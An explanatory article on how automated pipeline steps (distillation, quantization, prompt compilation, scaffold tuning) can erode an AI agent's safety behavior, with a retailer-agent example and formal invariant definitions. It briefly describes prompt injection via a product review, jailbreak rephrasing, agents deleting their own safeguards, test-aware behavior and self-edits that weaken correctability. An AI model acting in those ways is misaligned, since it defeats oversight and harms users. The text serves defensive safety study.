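# Preserving Safety Invariants Through Automated Pipeline Optimization

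## How AI systems are optimized automatically after training

Automated pipeline optimization uses software to search for a modified version of a trained AI system that scores better on a chosen metric. The new version may use less memory, cost less to run, or complete more of the tasks its owner cares about. Each procedure that produces such a version is called a pipeline step.

Engineers choose the metric for one purpose, but they usually want to preserve many other properties of the system. A pipeline step can raise the score and also unintentionally cause a system that used to refuse to help with fraud to start helping with it. A safety invariant is a stated safety property that must hold after a pipeline step if it held before. How easily a step can break an invariant depends on which parts of the system the step is allowed to change and which parts produce the safe behavior.

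### Weights, system prompts and scaffolds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Each weight is the strength of one connection in a neural network, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires general knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it by giving it sample answers to imitate or by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. After that, the weights stay fixed unless someone changes them.

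To deploy a model, a developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It describes the model's role and the rules for the job, sometimes with a few worked examples. A new system prompt can greatly change the model's behavior while its weights stay the same.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a payment. To do this, a model needs an agent scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code around it. Many recent papers call the scaffold a harness, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all code and configuration outside the model. The system prompt is therefore part of the scaffold, though engineers have separate software for optimizing it.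 *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, including preparing the model's input, keeping memory, handing work to helper agents, and enforcing boundaries through permissions, approvals and sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent's mistakes cannot affect anything outside.

### Where safety behavior sits

Developers train some safety behavior into the weights. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. Developers also train models on known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The trained model declines when asked for bomb-making instructions. This refusal is a tendency spread across the weights, not a rule written in code. Bengio and colleagues note that users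 can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Other safeguards are ordinary software around the model. A filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. An approval step holds up a consequential action until a person agrees to it. In OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review*, approval is a single setting on a tool. The sample support agent's tool for canceling orders includes the line "needsApproval: true" in its definition. When the model decides to cancel an order and calls the tool, the run pauses and the program records the pending action. The run resumes from its saved state after the application passes on a person's approval or rejection.

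The software around a model can matter as much as its training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models, refused none of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm test set when run as plain tool-using agents. Adding a safety scaffold and an explicit refusal tool, without further training, raised both models' refusal rates above 90%.

### A customer-service agent

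Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that answers questions, changes orders and pays refunds. The agent must follow three safety rules. It must refuse to help with fraud, such as writing a false damage claim. It must refuse to reveal or change anything in another customer's account. It must get a human employee's approval before paying a refund above $200.

Published guidance contains similar rules. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, deny requests about any other user, and get an explicit "yes" before changing an order. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows.

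The retailer's three rules are implemented in different parts of the system. The refusal to help with fraud comes from post-training, so it is in the weights. The rule about other customers' accounts is a sentence in the system prompt, but it also depends on the weights, because they affect how reliably the model follows instructions. The refund limit is a few lines of scaffold code, and it holds whatever the model generates, as long as those lines stay in place and every refund passes through them.

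### Four pipeline steps

The retailer's agent works, but it runs on a large and expensive model. OpenAI advises developers to build a prototype with the most capable model and then test whether smaller ones still give acceptable results. The retailer does this, then optimizes the agent in four steps.

Automatic optimization begins with distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher model. The student trains on the teacher's answers to a collection of customer requests, and all of its weights may change. The metric is how closely the student matches the teacher or how well it does on customer tasks, and the result is a smaller, cheaper model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A dataset that small has little room for refusals unless someone deliberately includes them.

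The next step is quantization, which stores the model's weights, and sometimes its activations (the intermediate results of its calculations), with fewer bits. The procedure starts with the student's weights, typically stored at 16 bits each, and may round them, often to 4 bits, which can distinguish only 16 values. The metric is memory or speed, usually with a check that general quality has barely dropped. The output is the same network at roughly a quarter of the size.

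The third step is prompt compilation, an automatic search for the instructions and examples that make a fixed model score best on a metric. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) describes one such framework, DSPy, which requires a set of training examples, a metric that grades each output, and a short program that specifies the task's inputs and outputs. DSPy may vary the wording, the examples or both, and it returns the best prompt it finds.

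Scaffold tuning widens the search from the prompt to everything around the model. It starts with an existing agent, a set of tasks and a way to score them, and may revise prompts, memory, tools and control flow to produce a new scaffold. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines the goal as maximizing the expected task score while keeping the model fixed. In its experiments, a coding agent reads earlier scaffolds, their scores and records of their runs, then proposes the next revision. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) traces the change from developers inspecting failed runs and rewriting the code by hand to programs that search for improvements automatically.

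Developers also combine optimization steps. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) stores all its models at 4 bits and distills the joint behavior of a model and its safety filter into a small learned prompt, so a device with little memory does not have to run the filter separately.

### Measuring safety on the example

To find out what the four steps have done, the retailer needs test cases, say 200 harmful requests that the agent should refuse and 200 ordinary ones. The original agent refuses 180 of the 200 harmful requests, so its refusal rate is 90%. It carries out 12 of them, so its attack success rate is 6%. A lower attack success rate is safer. "Attack" here covers plain harmful requests as well as elaborate jailbreaks.

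The remaining 8 requests count toward neither rate. The agent may have misunderstood them, or tried to help and failed. Such cases are common enough that subtracting one rate from 100% does not give the other. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent refused 36.3% of harmful coding requests and complied with 54.4% before any tuning, and did neither for about 9%.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. If the agent turns away 10 of the 200 ordinary customers, perhaps because a question about a broken vase resembled a false damage claim, its over-refusal rate is 5%. Large refunds need a separate measure. The agent should pause for approval even when a $900 request is legitimate, so the measure is the share of refunds above the limit that it pays without approval.

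An agent that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, but it would serve no customers, and the retailer would switch it off or replace it with one that refused less. An agent so damaged by quantization that it produced only gibberish would also have an attack success rate of zero. This is why *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), which trains agents to behave more safely, also checks their success on harmless tasks.

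Less extreme versions of the problem occur in practice. Lemos and colleagues tested a hand-written prompt for detecting jailbreaks that caught every one in their test, but more than a quarter of the prompts it flagged were normal. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), GPT-5 refused about 78% of harmful tasks and 8% of harmless ones in a scenario labeled realistic, compared with 91% and 18% in one labeled idealized. The same model refused nothing on AgentHarm without a safety scaffold. A refusal rate therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the test set, and comparing rates before and after an optimization step is only fair if the test stays the same.

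In *CAPO*, a method for optimizing prompts under constraints, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) point out that task accuracy, safety and over-refusal need different test inputs. An agent's score on 200 ordinary refund questions doesn't show how it would answer a fraudster, yet pipeline steps very often rely on this kind of score.

### Three ways to lose safety

The metric may not measure safety. When the retailer quantizes its student model and compares accuracy on ordinary questions, accuracy might fall by half a percentage point while refusals of fraud fall by twenty, and the comparison would not show the drop in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes this point in its title. Scaffold tuning has the same problem when revisions are accepted based on task results. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), for example, the validation gate compares a new scaffold's accuracy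 with that of the best version so far. Such losses are side effects, and refusals could also rise or stay the same, so a separate measurement is needed to detect any change. Reading the result does not always help either. *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that refusals fell sharply after tuning on a coding score, even though the resulting workflow looked innocuous.

A metric can also reward unsafe behavior. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the score for customer-service tasks as the fraction of conversations whose final state fully satisfies the user's stated request. Taken literally, this gives a correct refusal no credit unless the test's designers have entered "request denied" as the right outcome where the rules require it. Suppose the retailer compiles its prompt on old conversations, 5% of which contain requests that the agent should refuse. If the metric counts every refusal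 as an unresolved case, a prompt that makes the agent comply can gain up to five percentage points. A prompt without the sentence about other customers' accounts then scores higher than one with it, so a more thorough search is more likely to drop the sentence.

Finally, the search may raise the score by removing a safeguard. Pausing for approval takes time, and some customers leave before an employee answers. If the retailer scores its agent on refunds completed within ten minutes, a scaffold without the pause will do better. As with the compiled prompt, the metric creates the incentive, but the search can do this damage only if it is free to edit the safeguard. Such freedom is not unusual. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sensibly counts permission tiers and human-review gates among the parts that engineers may measure and revise, since badly matched permissions are one cause of agents' failures.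 After such an edit, every refund above $200 goes out unchecked, even though the model's own refusals may be no worse than before.

An automated search can stop a safety filter from running without deleting it. In OpenAI's agent software, input filters run only for the first agent in a chain, and output filters run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a revised scaffold moves refunds to a helper agent in the middle of the chain, the filters that used to cover refunds may no longer run at that point. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect.

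*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes agents that revise their own scaffolds. It warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold. It keeps its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify and recommends that others do the same. Because restoring an earlier scaffold would not recover money already paid out, Wei and colleagues call for authorization and spending limits on consequential actions, with controls independent of the scaffold being revised.

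## What a safety invariant is, and whether safety can be written as one

A spending limit that the search cannot edit is an invariant in the usual programming sense, a statement about a program that stays true throughout its run. Banking software might keep the invariant that no balance falls below zero. To prove it, a programmer shows that the statement is true at the start and that no single operation can make it false. The statement then holds after any number of operations, so the programmer doesn't have to check every possible run.

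### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. A run violates it at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, the retailer's agent violates a safety property the moment it pays a $900 refund without approval. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, such as every customer getting an answer. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

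Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. It also follows that a monitor can stop runs unnecessarily, even all of them, without violating a safety property. Adding a deadline turns some liveness requirements into safety properties. For example, "every customer gets an answer within ten minutes" fails at an identifiable moment, while "every customer eventually gets an answer" does not.

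### What compilers preserve and what they delete

The closest precedent for a pipeline step is the compiler. A compiler translates the source code that a programmer writes into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also rewrites the code to run faster. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states what users want from it:

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, Spec is any requirement on observable behavior, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Observable behavior means whether the program finishes, runs forever or crashes, and what it reads and writes. The compiler must preserve every Spec that S satisfies, but it need not fix a program that violates one. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code prescribes, and this single proof covers every such Spec.

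*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) shows with a short function that that definition leaves things out. The function reads a secret key, uses it, and overwrites it with zero before returning, so that an attacker who later gets access to the memory will not find it. Because no later line reads the zero, a standard compiler optimization called dead store elimination deletes the overwrite. The function still returns the same results, slightly faster, but the key stays in memory.

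Researchers had formally proved the optimization correct, and GCC, a widely used compiler, applies it by default whenever optimization is on, so this is not a bug in the usual sense. D'Silva and colleagues traced the problem to the proofs, which describe the program's variables and function calls but not the physical memory, where old values persist after a function returns. When they included leftover memory in the analysis, the same proof technique exposed the difference between the original and optimized programs. They suggested that programmers mark such code with a keyword, "secure", to forbid changes to how data is stored in memory. Two years later, *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the tricks developers were using to keep compilers from deleting such lines.

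An optimizer whose metric is accuracy on ordinary questions can remove a refusal to write a false damage claim, much as a compiler can remove the line that wipes the key. The retailer's case is worse in one respect, because C has a written standard against which to extend a proof, while nobody has an exact definition of "helping with fraud".

Deng and Namjoshi's *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (2016) examines whether a program can be checked for new leaks after dead store elimination has been applied. Checking that the new program computes the same results takes polynomial time. Checking whether it leaks more than the old one is PSPACE-complete for finite-state programs, so no efficient method is known, and for programs in general no algorithm can always decide it. Deng and Namjoshi instead built the security check into the optimization, which deletes an assignment only when it can show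 that the deletion adds no leak. This runs in polynomial time but keeps some assignments that could have been safely removed. It also leaves in place any leak that was in the original program.

### Five forms for a learned system

Let f be the system before a pipeline step and f′ the system after it. For a request x, let ℓ(f, x) be 1 if f handles x unsafely and 0 if safely. The risk R(f) is the average of ℓ(f, x) over the requests the system will receive. If "unsafe" means carrying out a harmful request, the retailer's agent has an estimated risk of 6% on harmful requests, which is its attack success rate. An invariant for this agent can take five forms.

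| Form | Condition after the step | The retailer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Structural rule | φ(s, a) is true for every action a in every state s | No refund above $200 goes out without an employee's approval |
| Pointwise rule | For every test case x, if ℓ(f, x) = 0 then ℓ(f′, x) = 0 | The agent still does not carry out any of the 188 requests it did not carry out before |
| Absolute limit | R(f′) ≤ α | The agent carries out at most 6% of harmful requests |
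| Relative limit | R(f′) ≤ R(f) + ε | The rate rises by at most one percentage point |
| Worst-case limit | R_g(f′) ≤ α for every group g of requests | The rate is at most 10% for fraud and at most 10% for other customers' accounts |

A structural rule (φ in the table is the check that an action must pass) sits in code outside the model and can be proved to hold. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) puts a monitor between the model and the world and argues by induction, as with the bank balance, that if the system is in a safe state and the monitor passes only actions that lead to safe states, the next state is safe too. The proof assumes that every action goes through the monitor, that the model cannot read or alter the monitor, and that natural-language intentions are translated faithfully into formal terms. Translation is easy for the refund limit, since an amount is already a number,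 but it would be most of the problem for fraud.

The rule must also be stored where the optimizer cannot modify it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a self-rewriting program cannot guarantee an invariant stored in its own source, because it can also rewrite the code that enforces the invariant.

Structural rules can apply to the optimizer's edits as well as to the agent's actions. *Enmo Safety* (2026) limits an automated search to two files, a set of filter rules and a safety prompt, and to one edit at a time, chosen from seven kinds. Before scoring an edit, the software checks that the edit leaves no pattern list empty and adds no phrase such as "always comply". If the search rejects an edit, the software restores the earlier version byte for byte. The phrase check blocks only listed wordings, so a paraphrase with the same effect could presumably get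 through.

The pointwise rule forbids negative flips, cases that the old system handled safely and the new one does not. The idea comes from work on accuracy. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count them instead as a share of the cases the old version got right. If 10 of the retailer's 188 safe cases turn unsafe, the rate is 5% by the older definition and 5.3% by the newer one.

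Flips are common even between versions from the same developer. On HumanEval, a coding test, Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive models. The older versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the newer ones failed between 10 and 17 of those. The older model's low confidence in some answers did not fully explain which ones would flip. Sheng and Lu had every model always choose its most probable next word, so that repeated runs would agree. A deployed agent usually samples its words with some randomness, so a case can flip between two runs of the same system. A strict pointwise rule would therefore need several runs per case and a decision about how many must be safe.

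Absolute and relative limits both apply to averages. An absolute limit lets a step raise risk by any amount that stays within the limit, so an agent's risk may rise from 1% to 5.9% under a 6% limit. A relative limit prevents that jump but allows the old system's flaws to remain, as Deng and Namjoshi's guarantee does. A relative limit also compares each version only with the previous one, so small permitted losses can accumulate over several steps.

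An average also differs in kind from a rule about single runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, point out that a system may have a mean response time below one second even though a few runs take far longer, so the limit cannot be checked against any run in isolation. They add that restricting a system to some of its existing behaviors never breaks a rule about single runs, but can break a rule about the whole set. Suppose the retailer's agent, asked for a false damage claim, refuses in 99 samples out of 100. A step that removes the randomness might keep only the one answer that complies. The risk on that request would then rise from 1% to 100%, even though the old system could also have given that answer.

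A worst-case limit applies the bound to each group of requests separately. The groups can be topics, languages, attack methods or, at the extreme, individual requests. With finer groups, averages mask fewer failures, but testing requires more cases.

### Hard cases

The agent that refuses everything is useless, but it passes all five tests. It is the equivalent of Schneider's monitor that stops every run, and it resembles Leroy's example of a compiler that counts as verified because it always reports an error. The remedy is to limit over-refusal too, for instance by letting the optimized agent refuse at most 7% of harmless requests if the original refused 5%. The optimizer's own metric would rule out total refusal, but if damaged goods rarely come up in the test conversations, an agent that refuses to discuss them would score almost as well as one that helps.

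An agent's average risk can stay the same while its failures change. Suppose that 160 of the retailer's 200 harmful requests concern fraud and 40 concern other customers' accounts. Before the step, the agent fails on 12 requests, all about fraud. Afterwards, it handles all the fraud requests safely but discloses account data in 12 cases. The risk is 6% both times, so the absolute and relative limits do not detect the change. The pointwise rule counts 12 negative flips, and the worst-case limit applies to the 30% failure rate on account requests. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that a new classifier can have a lower overall error than the old one and still fail on samples the old one got right. It also extends the idea of a flip to attacks.

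The pointwise rule would reject a step that repaired all 12 old failures and introduced one new one, even though that step would cut the risk to 0.5%. Whether the rejection is sensible depends on the new failure. A retailer may reasonably insist on no flips for disclosed account data but tolerate a few for mildly exaggerated complaints.

The hardest case is a hazard that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a product review, and the agent reads it and emails out discount codes. No test case covers this, so the four forms that rely on test cases cannot detect it. A structural rule might catch it if the scaffold allows only listed actions and emailing codes is not one of them. The refund limit also holds regardless of why the agent attempts a payment. Such rules work even when the cause is unforeseen, provided somebody foresaw the action. They offer little protection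 against harm done purely in words, because the agent must be free to write to customers.

### Can safety be a constraint?

If an invariant can be written in one of these forms, an optimizer can treat it as a constraint and look for the best task score only among systems that satisfy it. *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs such a search over the instructions and tools of a scientific agent. Its constraints concern scientific validity, such as consistent units and reproducible results, rather than safety, but the scheme would also work for safety constraints. A candidate is feasible if it reproduces the repair it came from, passes every integrity check and stays within its resource budget. The best feasible candidate replaces the current agent only if it scores strictly higher on separate validation tasks.

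The case for using this approach for safety depends on four premises: developers can state the behavior they want to keep, they can measure it, the measure stays valid when an optimizer works against it, and the test cases resemble deployment.

The key-wiping example is a natural objection to the idea that the behavior can be stated, because the specification omitted it even though the people who wrote it knew exactly what they wanted. Much of what people mean by safe behavior also depends on context. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) concede that constraints on such behavior are difficult to write by hand, so they learn them from examples labeled safe or unsafe. Each learned constraint is a linear inequality on the model's internal activations, and activations that satisfy all the inequalities count as safe. In *Discovering Agentic Safety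 Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent gets only a yes-or-no warning for dangerous actions and writes its own safety rules from experience. The goal is the highest reward with an expected total of zero warnings. The method relies on the language model's own reasoning instead of formal optimization, so the rules are not guaranteed to reach that goal.

These methods replace writing rules with the easier task of recognizing violations. Someone or something still has to recognize them, though, and nobody recognized the leftover key as a violation until it was pointed out. The premise holds for a list of stated behaviors but not for "safety" as a whole, and a developer who certifies the list should say that the certification covers only those behaviors.

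Measurement needs a judge, human or automatic, and judges make mistakes. Chen and colleagues' learned constraints classified about 91% of test cases correctly on two models and 84% on a third. Suppose the retailer's judge is wrong 9% of the time, equally often in both directions. A true rate of 6% would then read as about 14%, and an absolute limit of 6% would reject an acceptable system. A relative limit is less affected because the error is in both readings, so a true rise of five points would appear as about four. This works only while the judge errs equally often on both versions, and a distilled model's terser style could change the judge's error rate. Chance variation in a sample of 200 is a separate problem, which confidence bounds address.

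The result can also depend heavily on the model. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, tested seven invariants for agents that take irreversible actions such as transferring funds. On 60 adversarial tests, the safeguards raised the pass rate by about 74 percentage points for two models that were quick to act and by about 3 for a cautious one. Yin concludes that testing a safeguard on a single model shows very little. For a pipeline, this means measuring f′ itself rather than reusing a figure from the model it replaced.

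Optimization pressure is the most worrying premise. An optimizer that tries many candidates against one test set will find some that pass by luck, without any deception. A candidate whose true risk is 10% has about a 3% chance of failing on no more than 12 of 200 cases, and so meeting a 6% limit. Among 1,000 such candidates, around 30 would pass, and if unsafe compliance also raises the task score, the search will favor them.

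The retailer can guard against a lucky pass by testing the winning candidate on 200 new requests that played no part in the search, since the luck will usually not repeat. Zhang and colleagues keep separate sets of tasks for proposing changes, choosing among them and evaluating the outcome. *Enmo Safety* also uses a second model during the search to rewrite harmful prompts that the current safeguards handled into harder variants. These precautions address overfitting to known cases, but they are weaker against a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it, because new cases written in the same style would be just as recognizable.

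The last premise fails to some degree in every deployment, because customers change, new tools arrive, and attackers adapt to whatever the retailer has blocked. *AutoSpec* (2026) observes that even well-tested agents fail in new ways once in use. It proposes revising expert-written rules based on what users approve and reject while the agent runs, which repairs a rule after the failure has occurred.

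Two forms of invariant are less exposed to this problem. A structural rule does not depend on the mix of requests. A worst-case limit holds under some changes in the mix. If the risk is at most 10% in every group and stays so, shifting traffic between groups cannot push the average above 10%. This guarantee fails when new kinds of requests arrive or when requests within a group get harder. An average measured on last year's conversations has neither protection, so it should be read as describing only those conversations.

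### The epistemic objection

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. All five forms describe what a system does now. Wang and colleagues argue that for agents that modify themselves, including the way they learn, what matters in the long run is whether people can still correct them after they have changed. They call this teachability, meaning that after any permitted series of self-modifications, the agent can still take in new human information, including corrections and revised goals, and let it affect later decisions.

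They break the learner into five parts: what it can represent, how it updates, which edits to itself it accepts, what it remembers, and what it treats as reward. They say that current safety methods act mostly on memory and reward, and that an agent free to alter the other three parts could pass every behavioral test while losing the ability to learn from correction. In their simplest example, an agent learns from task reward and human feedback, and its self-edits gradually shrink the weight on the feedback. The agent keeps improving at its task and its update procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less.

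The evidence so far is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on synthetic data, once with a cap on the amount of optimization and once with 2.4 times that amount. Accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same corrective training, which improved accuracy on unseen correction data by 0.50 percentage points in the capped version and 0.44 in the other. The capped version's larger gain fits the theory, but the reported spread around each figure is several times larger than the difference between them. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy illustration.

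They call hard constraints "often the safest local defense", and their main proposal is another constraint, a "learnability floor", under which the system rejects any self-edit that would push its responsiveness to correction below a threshold. In the notation above, this is T(f′) ≥ τ, where T might be the change in behavior after a fixed batch of corrections. An edit must pass two gates, one for usefulness and one for teachability, and both must be outside the agent's control, for the reason given in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. The objection therefore adds another property to preserve but does not refute the idea of an invariant. The premise about measurement is harder to defend for teachability than for refusals, because a fixed batch of corrections samples only the corrections that somebody can already imagine needing.

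*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, takes a position between the two. It says safety properties should hold when an update is selected and when it is later stored and reused. A skill that was harmless when the agent adopted it should therefore be checked again when the agent applies it elsewhere.

How much this concerns the retailer depends on the pipeline step. Quantization and distillation run once, under an engineer's control, and if the result resists correction, the engineer can go back to the original weights. Scaffold tuning is closer to what Wang and colleagues describe, particularly when the agent proposes its own revisions and the process runs for months. By then, the last version anyone examined closely may lack most of what the business relies on, and going back to it would be expensive.

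## Quantization: what rounding a model's numbers does to its refusals

Even an engineer who can go back to the original weights has to notice that the quantized model is worse. Its scores on ordinary questions may not show this, because of how the rounding works and what it is designed to preserve.

### Rounding a few weights

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding as

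Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

Here x is a weight, the scale s is the distance between neighboring permitted values, and the zero-point z sets the position of the grid of permitted values. With b bits there are 2^b permitted values. A common choice is to set z to the smallest weight and s to the range of the weights divided by 2^b − 1.

For the weights −0.30, −0.07, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.45, a 4-bit grid has 15 gaps between its permitted values, so s = 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 and z = −0.30. The weight −0.07 lies 4.6 steps above the bottom of the grid. The procedure rounds 4.6 to the integer 5, stores it, and later reads it back as −0.05.

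| Original weight | Stored integer | Value after rounding | Value after rounding if the largest weight were 2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 2.70 |

The last column shows the effect of an outlier. One large weight increases the step size from 0.05 to 0.20, so the weights 0.02 and 0.11 become the same number. Most methods therefore give each channel or small block of weights its own scale, which takes a little extra memory. Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every input and often contain larger outliers.

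### What the procedure tries to preserve

Rounding every weight to its nearest permitted value keeps the weights close to the originals, but what matters more is the output of each layer. If W is a layer's weights and X its input activations, the reconstruction error is

E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

which is the sum of squared differences between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. The activations come from calibration data, a small sample of text that the engineer runs through the model. Wee and colleagues use 128 passages from Wikipedia.

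Methods differ in how they reduce this error. AWQ rescales important weights before rounding them. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. OSTQuant uses the identity WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X), where T is an invertible matrix. The product stays the same at full precision, but a good choice of T evens out the outliers before rounding.

All three are forms of post-training quantization, which lowers the precision of a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during further training, so the weights can adapt to it. It takes more compute and exposes the model to new training data, which matters for safety.

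Both kinds can give different layers different precision. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) considers a network with 36 layers and six possible bit-widths per layer. This allows about 10²⁸ combinations, too many to test, so methods have to estimate how sensitive each layer is to rounding. *Q-PACE* (Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much rounding each layer will raise the training loss and assigns precision accordingly. Such a rule would give no extra bits to a layer that matters for refusals and little else.

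### How a small error flips a refusal

A language model scores every candidate for the next word and usually picks one of the highest. Suppose someone asks the retailer's agent to write a false damage claim, and the model scores the first word of a refusal at 5.0 and the first word of the claim at 4.8. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, the agent starts writing the claim. The same error changes nothing on a question about opening hours, where the best word leads by 3. The opening words matter most because the rest of an answer tends to follow from them.

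The usual check after quantization is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). Perplexity averages over every word in the sample, and a sample of Wikipedia contains hardly any words that a refusal depends on.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. Across eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, they measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance, which is a negative flip rate restricted to refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3%, but 15.2% of its refusals turned into compliance. If the retailer's agent lost the same share of its 180 refusals, it would carry out about 27 more harmful requests, raising its attack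 success rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

Their explanation treats an activation, which is a long list of numbers, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in that space. Let α be the signal strength per dimension in the refusal directions, relative to the average over all dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio in those directions is then α times the overall ratio. If the overall signal is 1,000 times stronger than the rounding noise and α is 1/500, the refusal signal is only twice as strong as the noise.

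The evidence for the size of α is weak. Xu and colleagues argue that values between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain their results, but they did not measure such values in every model. Their account of outliers has stronger support. In Gemma-2-9B, the channels that matter for refusal had small ranges and shared a scale with outliers, much like 0.02 and 0.11 in the table. At 2 bits, the model lost 91.8% of its refusals, compared with 2.7% when each group of 64 channels had its own scale.

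Perplexity can also rise sharply when refusals barely change. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity climbed to 31, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

### Perplexity, safety tests and refusals

Wee and colleagues compared perplexity with accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, after rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits. CAQ, short for Contrastive Alignment Quantization, is their own method. Their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B include these:

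| Version | Perplexity | SafetyBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, 16 bits | 6.14 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, 16 bits | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, 4 bits with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, 4 bits with CAQ | 8.41 | 60.1 |

OSTQuant has better perplexity than CAQ but a worse safety score. The model in the first row, which has had no safety training, has the best perplexity of all, so an optimizer based only on perplexity would select it.

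SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, however, and choosing the safe answer from a list is a different skill from refusing a request. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original model, but human raters judged 37% of its free-form answers unsafe, compared with 7% of the original's.

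The reverse happened when Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, quantized the same model with GPTQ. Its SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that models should decline, rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

The CAQ result therefore shows that perplexity does not reliably track safety knowledge, but by itself it is little evidence about refusals. Wee and colleagues report that CAQ also gave the best resistance to harmful requests on Qwen2-7B. The SafetyBench score of 60.1 is probably somewhat too high, since they chose the method's two main settings using this same model's SafetyBench scores, and neighboring settings scored between 58.1 and 59.7.

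The clearest evidence on refusals is in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, which covers 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by less than two points while refusals dropped by more than ten. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the quality score rose by 8.5 points and refusals fell by 68. No quality measure was a reliable guide to safety, because each one moved in the same direction as safety in some models and in the opposite direction in others.

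### Why studies disagree

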